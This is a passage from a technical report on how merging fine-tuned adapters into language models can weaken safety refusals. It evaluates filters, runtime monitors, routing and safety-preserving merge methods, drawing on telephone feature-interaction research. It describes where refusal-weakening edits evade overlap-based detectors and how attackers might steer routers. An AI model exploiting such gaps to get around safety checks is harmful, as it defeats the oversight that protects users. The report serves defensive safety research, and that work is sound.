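The bound is sound, meaning that no unsafe merge can pass it if m and L are correct. But L has to allow for the worst change of a given size. In a model whose margin depends linearly on a million weights, a random change typically has about a thousandth of the effect of the worst change of the same size. Adapters are not random, but an ordinary mathematics adapter is still very unlikely to point exactly in the direction that weakens refusal most.

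It is also hard to find a good value for L, because a proof usually has to construct one from separate limits for each layer. *Towards Minimizing Feature Drift in Model Merging* (2025) bounds how much a task vector can affect performance by multiplying the effect of a change in one layer by the sensitivity of every later layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks of layers. If each block could amplify a change by at most a factor of 1.5, a change in the first block could grow by a factor of about 288,000 through the other 31. Even with a factor of 1.1, it could grow 19-fold. The amplification in one layer may partly cancel in the next, but multiplying the limits doesn't account for this. *CAT Merging* (2025) uses similar assumptions to bound how much one task vector can increase the error on another expert's task, but neither paper's bound concerns refusal.

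The margin that the bound would guarantee depends heavily on L. The next table shows this margin after adding public Llama-3.1 adapters, using the sizes that Aharon and colleagues measured, to an expert with a margin of 2. Both values of L are invented, since nobody seems to have calculated one for refusal in a model of this size.

| Added adapter | Size | Guaranteed margin, L = 0.5 | Guaranteed margin, L = 50 |
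|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.6 | −6.3 | −828 |
| Code | 1.7 | 1.15 | −83 |
| Medical | 1.6 | 1.2 | −78 |
| General language | 1.1 | 1.45 | −53 |
| Code, medical and general language together | 4.4 | −0.2 | −218 |
| Defective code adapter | 0.02 | 1.99 | 1 |

With L = 0.5, the bound would be useful, because three of the four working adapters pass individually and those three together fail only narrowly. With L = 50, only the defective adapter passes, and Aharon and colleagues had excluded it because its effect on the model is no larger than rounding error.

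Research on weight changes in small networks supports this. Zubair and colleagues say that earlier guarantees on how far a change of a given size can reduce the margin between two classes are often conservative. Their method does better partly because it tracks how each change affects the output, not only its size. Someone merging two known adapters could similarly analyse B itself instead of every possible change of B's size. This would give a tighter result but require a separate analysis for each pair, which the bound was meant to avoid.

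A hub could instead estimate L by adding a few hundred real adapters to an expert and recording the largest loss of margin per unit of size. The limits would probably be much more realistic, but they would no longer be guarantees, because a new adapter could weaken refusal more than any in the sample, especially if someone designed it to.

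## Predicting a bad merge from the weights

A hub could use a quick check to discard the pairs of adapters that are very unlikely to fail and test only the rest, since it does not need a guarantee for every pair. Telephone engineers call this filtering. Nakamura, Leelaprute and Kikuno describe it in *Deriving Interaction-Prone Scenarios in Feature Interaction Filtering with Use Case Maps* as a step before detection that roughly identifies the combinations prone to interact. Leelaprute, Nakamura and colleagues (2005) write in *Design and Evaluation of Feature Interaction Filtering with Use Case Maps* that detecting every interaction would take a lot of resources or even be infeasible.

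The European project of 1995 to 1997 made filtering part of an industrial process, described in *Comprehensive approach to service interaction handling*. As Kolberg and Magill explain, engineers first update the service descriptions and choose which services to analyse. They then filter the combinations, study the remaining ones in detail, and look for solutions.

Kolberg and Magill's own filter, which missed no interactions in their tests, describes a service only by who triggers it and how it changes a connection. Call forwarding turns a call from A to B into a call from A to C, and B triggers it. Outgoing call screening turns a call from A to C into an announcement played to A, and A triggers it. One of the filter's six rules flags a pair of services if the first redirects a call into a connection that the second blocks. This rule catches the earlier case in which Alice reaches a blocked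 number through Bob's phone. The filter tries A, B, C and the announcement in every possible role, which gives 24 arrangements for a pair that involves all four.

The filter ignores timing and the contents of screening lists, and assumes that a screening service always blocks the call. It therefore flags some pairs that would never clash for real subscribers, but an incomplete list can't cause it to discard a pair that would clash.

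### Why a filter must rarely miss

Bredereke (1995), in *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems*, developed criteria that a computer can check. He offers them as a necessary but "less than sufficient" condition for an interaction, so an engineer can drop any pair of features that doesn't meet them. Someone has to examine the remaining pairs by hand, because they may still be harmless. In a first case study of the later, more sophisticated criteria, Bredereke used his tools to find the known interactions and two more that had been missed during specification.

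If a condition is sufficient for interaction, every pair of experts that meets it interacts, but pairs that don't meet it may interact too. The condition can therefore be used to reject pairs, but not to clear them.

Missing an unsafe pair is much worse than flagging a safe one. If 1% of the 280,875 pairs that 750 adapters form are unsafe, there are about 2,800 unsafe pairs. A filter that discards 90% of all pairs reduces the work from 112 million answers to 11 million, and each false alarm adds another 400. But if the filter misses a fifth of the unsafe pairs, about 560 of them go untested, and users may think that the hub has cleared them.

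It is also hard to show that a filter rarely misses unsafe pairs. If the hub tested 300 randomly chosen discarded pairs and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe pairs among all discarded pairs would be 1%, no better than the share before filtering. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hub would have to test about 3,000 without a failure.

### A filter for software features

Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, examined whether a program's source code can narrow the search for interactions between features. They studied two configurable programs, the encryption library mbedTLS and the database SQLite. An internal interaction is a place in the code where one feature calls another. An external interaction appears in the program's behaviour, in this case as a combination of features that runs faster or slower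 than expected from their separate effects. To find the external interactions, they had to benchmark every configuration.

mbedTLS has 134,057 valid combinations of two or three features. The researchers kept only those whose features occur together in some internal interaction, which left 452 combinations, including all 16 external interactions. In SQLite, the same step cut 524 combinations to 131 and kept all three external interactions.

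However, the mbedTLS result depends on manual work. The automatic analysis could not follow function pointers, which let one part of a program call another indirectly. The researchers therefore added 11 internal interactions they had noticed while reading the code. Eleven of the 16 external interactions match only these additions, so the automatic filter alone would have kept five.

The researchers predicted an external interaction for each of the 73 internal ones that the tool had found, but only three predictions were right. The code was therefore useful for ruling out combinations, provided that the analysis covered every route by which features affect each other, but it was a poor guide to which of the remaining combinations would matter.

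### Comparing two task vectors

For merges, a filter would have to work from the task vectors. Zhu and colleagues computed three measures of how two task vectors relate. The five-weight example from the beginning illustrates the first two measures. Its task vectors are (6, −4, 1, 5, −1) for mathematics and (4, 7, 1, 1, −3) for medicine.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if their directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their sizes. Here the sum is 24 − 28 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 5 and the sizes are 8.9 and 8.7, so the cosine similarity is 0.06.

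The sign conflict rate is the share of weights that the two experts change in opposite directions. Only weight 2 has such a conflict, so the rate is one in five. Zhu and colleagues count only weights where neither change is negligible. If changes smaller than 3 in magnitude are negligible, only weights 1 and 2 count, and the rate becomes one in two.

The third measure is how much two experts' main directions overlap. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input pattern and adds one output pattern. The strongest pieces give the main directions. This measure can detect overlap that cosine similarity misses. Suppose expert A passes input 1 to output 1 and expert B passes input 2 to output 1. They change different weights, so their cosine similarity is 0, but they both add to the same output.

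Such measures are unlikely to help much. The joint term in the Taylor expansion was AᵀHB, but cosine similarity is based on AᵀB, and A and B alone don't determine H. They don't determine the gradient g either, and accumulation depends on how each expert's changes align with g. Two orthogonal experts can each lower the margin by 2 despite having a cosine similarity of zero.

### What the tests of these measures found

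In Zhu and colleagues' study, neither weight measures nor measures of training-data similarity predicted the interaction ratio. The test used only nine new pairs, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. But another of their results also suggests that weight measures are poor predictors. On the smallest model, two adapters trained on the same task were hardly more alike in direction than two trained on different tasks (the difference in cosine similarity was 0.0045, which could be chance). Yet on code prompts, the interaction ratio varied between pairs about as much as it did on the next larger model.

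Predicting from the experts' tasks worked better, as the example of the summarisation and translation experts shows. *Morse* describes a software tool based on a similar idea. The tool deduces which features can't interact from simple requirements that capture specialists' knowledge of a field, and an engineer can trace each deduction. A hub could try this with adapters, but only those their developers have documented.

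Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested the geometric idea in another way. They trained adapters for separate subject areas, such as art and history, and merged them in twos and threes. One method took a plain average, and the other averaged the adapters' directions and sizes separately, which should help if conflicts between directions cause the damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, merges of two answered 0.53% of the questions correctly with either method. They conclude that cosine similarity and orthogonality (being at right angles) are weak predictors of how well adapters combine, and that the conflict probably arises in the activations.

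This is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. In three of the subject areas, a single adapter raised accuracy from 0.7% to 12.4%, and merging lost almost all of that gain. In another of the paper's comparisons, one adapter raised accuracy by only about 1 point on average. When nearly every merge scores close to zero, no measure can predict which ones will do better. The questions also tested factual knowledge, not refusal.

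*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) seems to give geometry a larger role. It reports that, with ordinary training, higher-rank adapters overlap more, and it treats this overlap as interference. However, the comparison measures only overlap, not loss of skill or refusal. Part of the increase may also be due to chance. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, two unrelated sets of eight directions overlap by 0.2% on average, and two sets of 128 by 3%.

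### Overlap with a safety subspace

A measure that includes some information about refusal should have a better chance. Ma and colleagues compare each task vector with a safety subspace, a small set of directions that stand for refusal in the base model's weights. They calculate the overlap in four steps:

1. Take the base model and a public copy of it from which someone has removed the refusal direction. Subtract the copy's weights from the base model's.
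2. In each layer, break up this difference into simple pieces and keep the output directions of the strongest ones. These directions span the safety subspace. The researchers mostly kept eight, although one was enough for some purposes.
3. Split the expert's weight change in the same layer into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it.
4. Divide the sum of the squared entries of the inside part by the sum of the squared entries of the whole change.

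The overlap is between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, and the safety subspace consists of only the first output. An expert's weight change has rows (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The squared entries add up to 20 overall and 2 in the first row, so the overlap is 2/20 = 0.1.

The method does not require harmful requests or merging. The subspace is related to refusal, because its main direction is the one Ma and colleagues removed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the experiment described earlier.

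For an expert with its refusals removed, the overlap was about 0.99 on all three of the main base models. For the mathematics expert it was about 0.001 on all three, as it was for the code, medicine, finance and law adapters on Qwen. The high overlap is partly circular, since the recipe that removed the expert's refusals also produced the copy that defines the subspace. The low values are more informative. The medical adapter's weight change was 78% as large as the one that removed refusals, so its low overlap isn't simply due to a tiny change. But 0.001 is also roughly chance level, since a random change has an average overlap of 0.002 with eight directions in a layer of 4,096 outputs.

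### What the overlap misses

Ma and colleagues also calculated the overlap for five other public models whose makers had tried to make them refuse less. The table shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which itself answered 20% of the harmful requests. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Expert | Overlap | Expert alone | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.001 | – | 24 |
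| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.034 | – | 28 |
| Refusals removed with the recipe that defined the subspace | 0.99 | 61 | 46 |
| Refusals removed by a second developer | 0.32 | 68 | 62 |
| Earlier version by the second developer | 0.003 | 21 | – |
| Uncensored model by a third developer | 0.29 | 67 | – |
| Later version by the third developer | 0.002 | 42 | – |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 63 | 47 |

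The model in the last row had the same overlap as the code adapter. Merging it at a coefficient of 0.6 raised the static attack success rate from 20% to 47%, and the rate under the GCG attack from 48% to 62%. A hub that filtered merges by overlap would have cleared this one and flagged another that did about the same damage.

With a cut-off of 0.1, the filter would flag three of the five dangerous public models and miss two. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0015 would catch one more, but would also flag the second developer's earlier version, which hardly differs from the base model in safety. No cut-off separates the remaining dangerous model from the ordinary skills. A higher overlap also does not mean greater danger, since the merge with an overlap of 0.32 answered more harmful requests than the one with 0.99.

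The Alpaca adapter is a different kind of miss because nobody meant it to weaken refusal. Ma and colleagues count its overlap of 0.034 as low, although it is about 30 times that of the other ordinary adapters. A cut-off of 0.01 would have flagged it. But the overlap probably didn't cause the damage, because the merged model still answered 29% of the harmful requests after the researchers projected out the part of the adapter inside the subspace. One adapter of this type isn't enough evidence to tell whether a slightly raised overlap is a useful warning.

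The measure is also unsigned, so an expert that strengthens refusal along these directions gets the same score as one that weakens it. It ignores the size of the change too. The largest and smallest working adapters that Aharon and colleagues measured had sizes of 16.6 and 1.1. If the large one had an overlap of 0.001 and the small one 0.1, the large one would still change the weights more inside the subspace, by 0.52 compared with 0.35.

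Ma and colleagues tried to predict how much a merge would increase the success of adaptive attacks, each time using two base models to predict the third. The predictions were no better than chance, but with three base models and two skills, the test could have detected only a strong relationship. The shape of the subspace didn't show which base models resist such attacks either. In Phi-4-mini, which resisted the stock jailbreak wordings, the main direction was 96 times as strong as the second. The ratios were 90 and 69 in the two Qwen models, which didn't resist those wordings.

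Ma and colleagues mention that Hurtado (2026) found a similar limit in a related signal, which detects refusal removal by the same recipe but misses edits that use several directions or have low rank. This is a serious gap for a hub because most adapters have low rank.

All of these results concern one expert at a time. The overlap can indicate that an expert weakens refusal, but not whether two harmless experts will interact.

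### Checking that an adapter is what it claims to be

The weights are more useful for finding defective adapters. Aharon and colleagues audited adapters and failed those with a wrong base model or a negligible weight change. They found that including the failed adapters inflates the measured interference (the loss of skill from merging) by about 10 percentage points.

An adapter trained on the wrong version of the base model adds changes fitted to different weights. An adapter that barely changes the weights can also mislead, because a merge may seem to have lost a skill that the adapter never supplied. It would pass a safety test as easily as the base model does, and its overlap with a safety subspace could be as low as that of an adapter that learned a real skill.

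On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, two of the four candidates failed the audit. Without these checks, conclusions about which experts conflict are therefore unreliable, and so is any filter a hub might build from past merges.

An adapter can pass the audit without helping the merge. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best merge coefficients and allowed negative ones, the best value for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, so the merge did better with part of that adapter subtracted. Strength also matters. The merge of four adapters lost skills at full strength but performed about as well as the base model at a coefficient of 0.5.

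### How a hub could use a filter now

The provenance checks should come first, because they take little effort and a failure is a good reason to exclude an adapter. A high overlap with the safety subspace is also a good reason to reject an expert or examine it closely, since all three public models with an overlap above 0.1 were dangerous. Experts with a low overlap should still be tested, because a high overlap may be close to a sufficient condition for danger, in Bredereke's terms, but it isn't a necessary one.

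Testing the experts directly is feasible anyway. Sending 400 harmful requests to each of 10,000 adapters produces 4 million answers, while sending them to every pair would produce 20 billion. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a test is more sensitive than the overlap, whose main advantage is that it needs no data.

The results of these tests would probably make a better filter for pairs than the weights do. The hub could measure how much each expert lowers the log-odds of refusal, add the two drops for every pair, and test the pairs with the largest total drop first. This would find many failures caused by accumulation. It would miss pairs that fail only through interaction, so the hub should also test a random sample of the pairs it ranks as safe. Since no experiment has yet found two ordinary experts that are clearly safe apart and unsafe together, any failure in that sample would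 give researchers a first real case for testing a filter.

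## Detecting and resolving conflicts while the model runs

A test before release covers only the requests it includes, and a filter may miss some unsafe combinations. A developer can also check each request for conflicts as it arrives and stop a bad answer before the user sees it. Telephone engineers built systems like this when they could no longer check all features in advance.

### Why telephone companies began checking live calls

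*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) explains that experienced designers could once find conflicts between telephone features by hand, because there were few features and the company that built the switch had written most of them. Deregulation brought in features from rival firms that "cannot or will not exchange information" (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003). The operator could not rewrite these features, and its own switching software was often too old and poorly documented to change safely. But the operator could observe the messages that passed between the features and the rest of the network.

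### How the feature manager tries out responses

Earlier systems relied on tables that listed which features conflicted, so someone had to update them for every new feature. Marples and Magill's feature manager needed no such tables. It is a program that sits between the features and the telephone lines, and it can delay or block any message. Each feature runs inside a wrapper that can copy it and restore its earlier state. Suppose Carol calls Bob while his line is busy, and Bob has both call waiting and call forwarding. As Reiff-Marganiec describes it, the manager then works as follows:

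1. It sends the event, "line busy", to all the features and collects their responses. Call waiting responds with a tone for Bob, and call forwarding with a new destination for the call.
2. It passes one response, such as the tone, back to copies of the features, in case it triggers another feature. It repeats this until no feature responds.
3. It records the resulting sequence of messages, returns the features to their earlier state, and tries the other response.
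4. When it has recorded every sequence, someone chooses one. Only then does the manager send the messages to the telephone lines.

The manager detects conflicts in which several features respond to the same event, as here, or one feature's response triggers another feature. It can't detect conflicts in which one feature keeps an event from reaching another, because the second feature then sends no message to observe.

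The method also requires that features have no lasting effects while the manager tries them out. If a feature had already charged a customer, restoring its earlier state would not return the money.

The main weakness was that a network operator's employee had to make the final choice by hand, unless the database already held a decision for the same conflict.

### Choosing a response automatically

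Calder and colleagues found in their review that run-time methods made the best choices when they had information about the features in advance, but a competitive market made this information hard to get. Hybrid methods try to avoid this problem by preparing general rules in advance, without mentioning particular features. Reiff-Marganiec's rules describe message sequences that make no sense to a user, such as connecting one person to two different recordings.

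In one of his examples, a caller dials and three features respond. Teen Line announces that the PIN was wrong, split billing divides the cost between the two parties, and reverse charging bills the person called. The program can use one, two or all three responses in any order, which gives 15 sequences. Under one rule, split billing and reverse charging contradict each other, which removes the eight sequences that contain both. Of the remaining seven, the program keeps the four that satisfy two features, then picks one by priority or by its position in the list.

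The order of these steps matters. If the program first kept the sequences that satisfy the most features, only the six with all three responses would remain, and all six contain the contradiction.

Reiff-Marganiec tested the method on 105 pairings of 14 features, including each feature with itself. Four rules resolved every conflict the program detected, usually with both features still active. But he wrote the rules after studying the same features, and he judged the results himself. He points out that no general method can show that a set of rules is complete, and a missing rule can let a bad sequence through.

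The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of features and the length of their responses. The table shows four of his larger cases, run on a computer from around 2000.

| Features that responded | Steps in all sequences | Seconds to build them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6,810 | 3.76 |
| 6 | 866 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 44,066 | 32.24 |

Abandoning each sequence as soon as it broke a rule reduced the longest time to 19 seconds. Most of that time was spent on one inefficient lookup, so a better program could have been much faster. He ran these tests on a model of the features, not on a working telephone exchange.

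A second hybrid method uses the short descriptions from Kolberg and Magill's filter, but applies them only when the feature manager detects one feature triggering another during a call. For example, Bob might have one feature that automatically returns Alice's call and another that blocks outgoing calls to her number. According to their descriptions, the first feature turns a call from Alice to Bob into a call from Bob to Alice, and the second turns that call into a recorded message. A rule about redirected calls that end in a recording identifies the conflict.

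In *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, Kolberg, Magill and colleagues report results for both methods on 49 scenarios with ten features. Reiff-Marganiec's method found what they considered the best solution in all 28 scenarios where features responded to the same event. They say the decision was sometimes subjective in the other 21, where one feature triggered another.

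### What a fixed priority can settle

Giving each feature a priority is simpler than exploring every sequence. Jackson and Zave built a telephone architecture, Distributed Feature Composition, around a fixed order of features. Each feature is a separate program, and a call passes through a chain of them. If Bob's phone is busy, the busy signal travels back along the chain, and the first feature that handles busy lines can absorb it. If it does, the features behind it never receive the signal, so they don't compete for the call.

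This is one of the few approaches to feature interaction with a substantial record of use in industry. According to the project's history, *Distributed Feature Composition*, its developers delivered eleven advanced features in two months for a trial of AT&T's internet telephone service. The service later had 100,000 customers. AT&T also used the architecture for its internal teleconferencing.

But a priority only determines which feature acts first, not whether the result makes sense. In the billing example, Reiff-Marganiec also tried adding up weights, with −1 for the PIN announcement and 2 for each billing feature. The sequences with both contradictory billing messages had the highest total, 4. The right destination for Alice's calls also depends on whether Bob is her secretary or has lent her his office, which a fixed order can't take into account. Some conflicts need more than an order,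 and *About Feature Interaction* describes a later paper in which Zave adds shared conventions for features, such as forwarding, that change the addresses on a call.

A merged model could be made to refuse whenever its base model would. This rule would stop many harmful answers, but it could also remove abilities that an expert was trained to add. For example, a medical expert may have learned to answer legitimate questions about doses that the base model refuses, and the rule would block those answers too.

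### Comparing a merge with its parts on one request

A developer could check a merge in much the same way as the feature manager checks features. For each request, the developer runs the base model, the base model with each expert alone, and the merge, then compares their outputs before releasing the merge's answer. An answer is easy to discard as long as nobody has seen it. If the model can send messages or run programs, the developer also has to hold back those actions until the comparison is complete.

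| Base model | Experts, each alone | Merge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | All refuse | Answers | The combination has weakened refusal |
| Refuses | One answers | Answers | That expert has weakened refusal, or has learned to answer a legitimate request |
| Answers | All answer | Answers | The request is harmless, or all the models fail on it |
| Answers | All answer | Refuses | The combination has caused an unnecessary refusal |

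The first row shows the case to flag. This check applies the earlier two-by-two test to one live request and extends it to any number of experts. Researchers have used such comparisons to study merges, but nobody seems to have reported using one to protect a deployed model, so the argument for it as a safeguard still relies only on an analogy with telephony.

A flag records only whether each model refused, so by itself it does not distinguish accumulation from interaction. The developer can tell the two apart by comparing the models' refusal margins, as in the earlier examples.

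After flagging a request, the system could return the base model's refusal and save the request for the developer. It could also combine the models' outputs instead of their weights, by adding the experts' scores for each possible next token and subtracting the base model's. Zhu and colleagues used this calculation as their additive prediction, so the result has no interaction by definition. In the earlier interaction example, the combined output would have a margin of 2, and the system would refuse. In the accumulation example, it would still answer, because the experts' separate losses remain.

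### What the comparison costs and how often it is wrong

With n adapters, the check involves n + 2 models, so seven adapters require nine. If all nine wrote full answers, the service would generate about nine times as much text. But safety-trained models mostly refuse in their opening words, so a short sample may be enough. If the merge writes 500 tokens and each of the other eight models writes 20, the check adds 160 tokens, or about a third more text. Each model also has to process the request itself, which can take a lot of compute if the request is long.

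The developer can avoid most of this computation by running the base model first. If the base model answers, the first row of the table can't apply, so the developer doesn't need to run the experts. If the base model refuses 2% of requests, the check needs at most 1 + 0.02 × 7 = 1.14 extra runs per request on average, or about 23 extra tokens.

False alarms are probably a bigger problem than cost. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the merged model answers 50 harmful requests that all its parts refuse. The parts also all refuse 1% of the harmless requests, and the merged model correctly answers a fifth of those. That produces 1,998 false alarms, so only about 2% of the flags are real failures. Harmful requests are also rare in most real services, so a judge model would have to check the flagged answers before anyone acted on them.

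Random sampling also causes false alarms. If the base model, two experts and the merge each answer a request 10% of the time, merging has changed nothing, but there is still a 7.3% chance (0.9³ × 0.1) that the base model and both experts refuse while the merge answers. Comparing refusal probabilities would avoid this error.

The comparison also misses every request on which the parts themselves fail. Reiff-Marganiec assumed that each telephone feature works correctly by itself, and this check relies on a similar assumption, which does not always hold for language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one Llama model with 3 billion weights refused only 0 to 2% of harmful requests before any merging, so the check could flag at most 2% of them on that model. It would also miss jailbreaks that already work on the base model.

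A monitor might use less compute if it ran only the merged model and watched its activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) proposed a method of this kind in *Watch the Weights*. They subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's, find the main directions of the difference, and check how strongly the model's activations align with those directions while it runs. Unusually strong alignment can be a sign that a request has triggered behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. They developed the method for single fine-tuned models, for example to detect backdoors.

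For a merge, a developer could calculate the directions separately for each expert and run the full comparison only when a request activates several experts at once. This would be a new use of the method, and it might miss failures in which each expert's activity looks normal.

### Sending each request to one expert

A developer can avoid combining the weights by keeping the adapters separate and using a router, a small program or model that chooses one adapter for each request. This restores something like the boundary between telephone features, because each expert receives and returns text, and other software can inspect or block what passes between them. The router also records which adapter wrote each answer. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which presents a merging method, acknowledges that merging makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to an adapter's supplier, and so harder to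 audit the model for safety.

Routing's main advantage is that the team's earlier tests stay valid, because every answer comes from the base model with one expert at full strength, which is what the team tested. If all the experts refuse a request, the routed system refuses it too. If seven experts each answer at most 1% of a list of harmful requests, the routed system answers at most 7%. It would reach 7% only if the experts failed on different requests and the router always chose the one that fails. Tests of the individual experts don't provide such a limit for a merged model.

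This argument holds only if the router chooses exactly one adapter for the whole answer. Blending two adapters creates a merge for that request, so the guarantee no longer applies. Switching adapters mid-answer is also risky, because an expert that would have refused at the start may continue a harmful answer that another expert began.

Routers make mistakes, and an attacker may learn to word requests so that they reach the weakest expert. The team should therefore test every expert on the harmful requests from every field, not only those from its own field. With seven experts and seven lists of 400 requests, that is 19,600 answers, compared with 2,800 for a single merged model. But the team doesn't have to repeat these tests when it changes the router, or test combinations of experts separately. Adding an eighth expert with its own list requires 6,000 more answers.

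The team loses the ability to use two skills in one answer. A question about adjusting a dose for a patient's weight may need both the medical and the mathematics expert, but the router has to choose one. The service must also store all the adapters and load the right one for each request. The adapters may not take much space, since a hundred GPT-3 adapters of 35 MB would add only 3.5 GB to a 350 GB model, but *Compress then Merge* cites the overhead of storing, serving and managing them as a reason to merge.

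Routing also helps only if the individual adapters are useful. Aharon and colleagues ran public adapters one at a time and compared them with the base model on six adapter-benchmark pairs. Only one pair showed a clear improvement, of 1 point in mathematics, while three showed a loss. A team should run this comparison before it builds a router or merges adapters.

Separate experts can still interact through text, because one expert's answer may become part of the next expert's request, much as one telephone feature's response can trigger another. A router that offers several specialists in one service could also make it easier to split up a harmful task, the kind of misuse that Jones and colleagues studied. Unlike interactions inside merged weights, these exchanges leave a readable record that a monitor can check.

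No published study seems to compare how often routed and merged versions of the same adapters answer harmful requests. Without such measurements, the argument for routing is that it uses only tested models. That argument is sound for the requests the team tested. Comparing the two systems on other requests, especially adaptive attacks that target the router, would require measuring both.

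## Merging in ways meant to preserve safety

A developer can also try to combine the experts so that they don't conflict. Cameron and Velthuijsen called this avoidance, and telephone engineers practised it by restricting how developers could connect features. When merging models, a developer can similarly add a change that strengthens refusal, leave out the parts of an expert that look dangerous, or choose the merge coefficients with safety in mind.

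Researchers designed most of these methods to repair an expert that had already lost some of its safety. Both of the team's experts passed their tests, so these methods may do nothing to prevent an unsafe combination.

### Adding a change that strengthens refusal

The simplest approach is to merge safety in as one more skill. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced an early version called RESTA. RESTA subtracts the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of a safe version, and adds the difference, called a safety vector, to a fine-tuned expert. For experts made from Llama-2, this lowered the average share of unsafe answers across their fields from 33.57% to 12.17% with adapters and from 22.16% to 4.34% with full fine-tuning.

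A safety vector raises the refusal margin, so experts can weaken refusal more before the merged model becomes unsafe. If the vector adds 4 to the margin, the merge in the earlier accumulation example goes from −1 to 3. So does the merge in the interaction example, as long as the vector doesn't interact with the experts. The vector can also raise the margin of harmless requests. With the same increase, a request at −3, which the model rightly answers, would end up at 1, and the model would refuse it.

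These methods can also reduce a model's skills. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied RESTA to a mathematics expert made from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on school mathematics from 54.6% to 77.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 56.3%. Song and Zheng write more generally that removing unwanted behaviour aggressively often damages fluency and skills, while a cautious merge may not remove enough of it.

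Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, trained a safety adapter on at most 30 harmful requests with suitable refusals. They combined it with a task adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat, weighting the safety adapter by λ and the task adapter by 1 − λ. GPT-4 rated each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many answers got the worst rating.

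| Coefficient of the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the worst rating | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

They report this as a 42% reduction, but the rate fell by 42 percentage points, or about 95% of its original value. The merge with a coefficient of 0.4 also refused more safe requests that only sound harmful, so they consider 0.3 the more balanced choice. But at 0.3, a third of the answers still got the worst rating.

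Nearly three quarters of the improvement came in the last step, from 0.3 to 0.4. Even in log-odds, that step had about ten times the effect of going from 0.2 to 0.3. Part of this jump may have occurred because the merged model stopped opening its answers with a promise of complete obedience. The task adapter had learned this opening in training, and GPT-4, the judge, rated answers that used it as harmful even when a refusal followed. That training had also made the task adapter unsafe before any merging, so the experiment tested whether merging could repair an unsafe adapter, not whether safe experts stay safe when merged.

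### Adding a domain expert to a safety-trained model

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) present a method called MergeAlign. It starts from a pretrained model without safety training and adds two task vectors, one from a domain expert and one from the safety-trained chat model:

merged weights = pretrained weights + τ(domain) + τ(chat)

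The pretrained weights plus τ(chat) are the chat model, so this is the chat model with one expert added at full strength. Unlike in the team's merge, the expert was fine-tuned from the pretrained model, so it had no safety training to preserve.

The method worked well for medicine and finance on Llama-3-8B. The medical merge safely answered 99.67% of 3,021 test prompts. Training the medical expert directly on human preferences achieved 81.46% with an adapter and 89.55% with full fine-tuning. The merge also scored slightly higher on medical questions, at 61.3% compared to 59.8% and 58.6%.

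With experts from the Qwen-2.5 family, the merge made the code expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made the mathematics expert less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to weight changes, which could explain the loss of skill but not the loss of safety. If the chat vector makes the pretrained model safer, as safety training should, but makes the mathematics expert less safe, its effect on safety reverses depending on what else is in the merge. As explained earlier, no change of scale can remove such an interaction. The result may still be weak evidence about refusal specifically, because the merge could have damaged the model in general.

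### Repairing only the layers that look unsafe

Djuhera and colleagues designed SafeMERGE to disturb the expert less. They first train a safety adapter on up to 2,500 examples, which they can reuse for other experts of the same base model. They then check the expert's adapter layer by layer:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the safety-trained model's. The difference, V, represents what safety training changed in this layer.
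2. Project the expert's weight change, ΔW, onto the directions in V, by multiplying it by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the size of V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection. A low value means that the expert changed the layer in directions unrelated to safety training.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with a mixture of ΔW and the safety adapter's change in that layer. Otherwise, leave it alone.

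The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. In one of the reported settings, the mixture was 70% expert and 30% safety adapter.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that mathematics experts answered harmfully. Safe LoRA, an earlier method, projects an adapter onto the safety directions, and SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the expert's training data.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Mathematics expert | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeInstruct | SafeMERGE |
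|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

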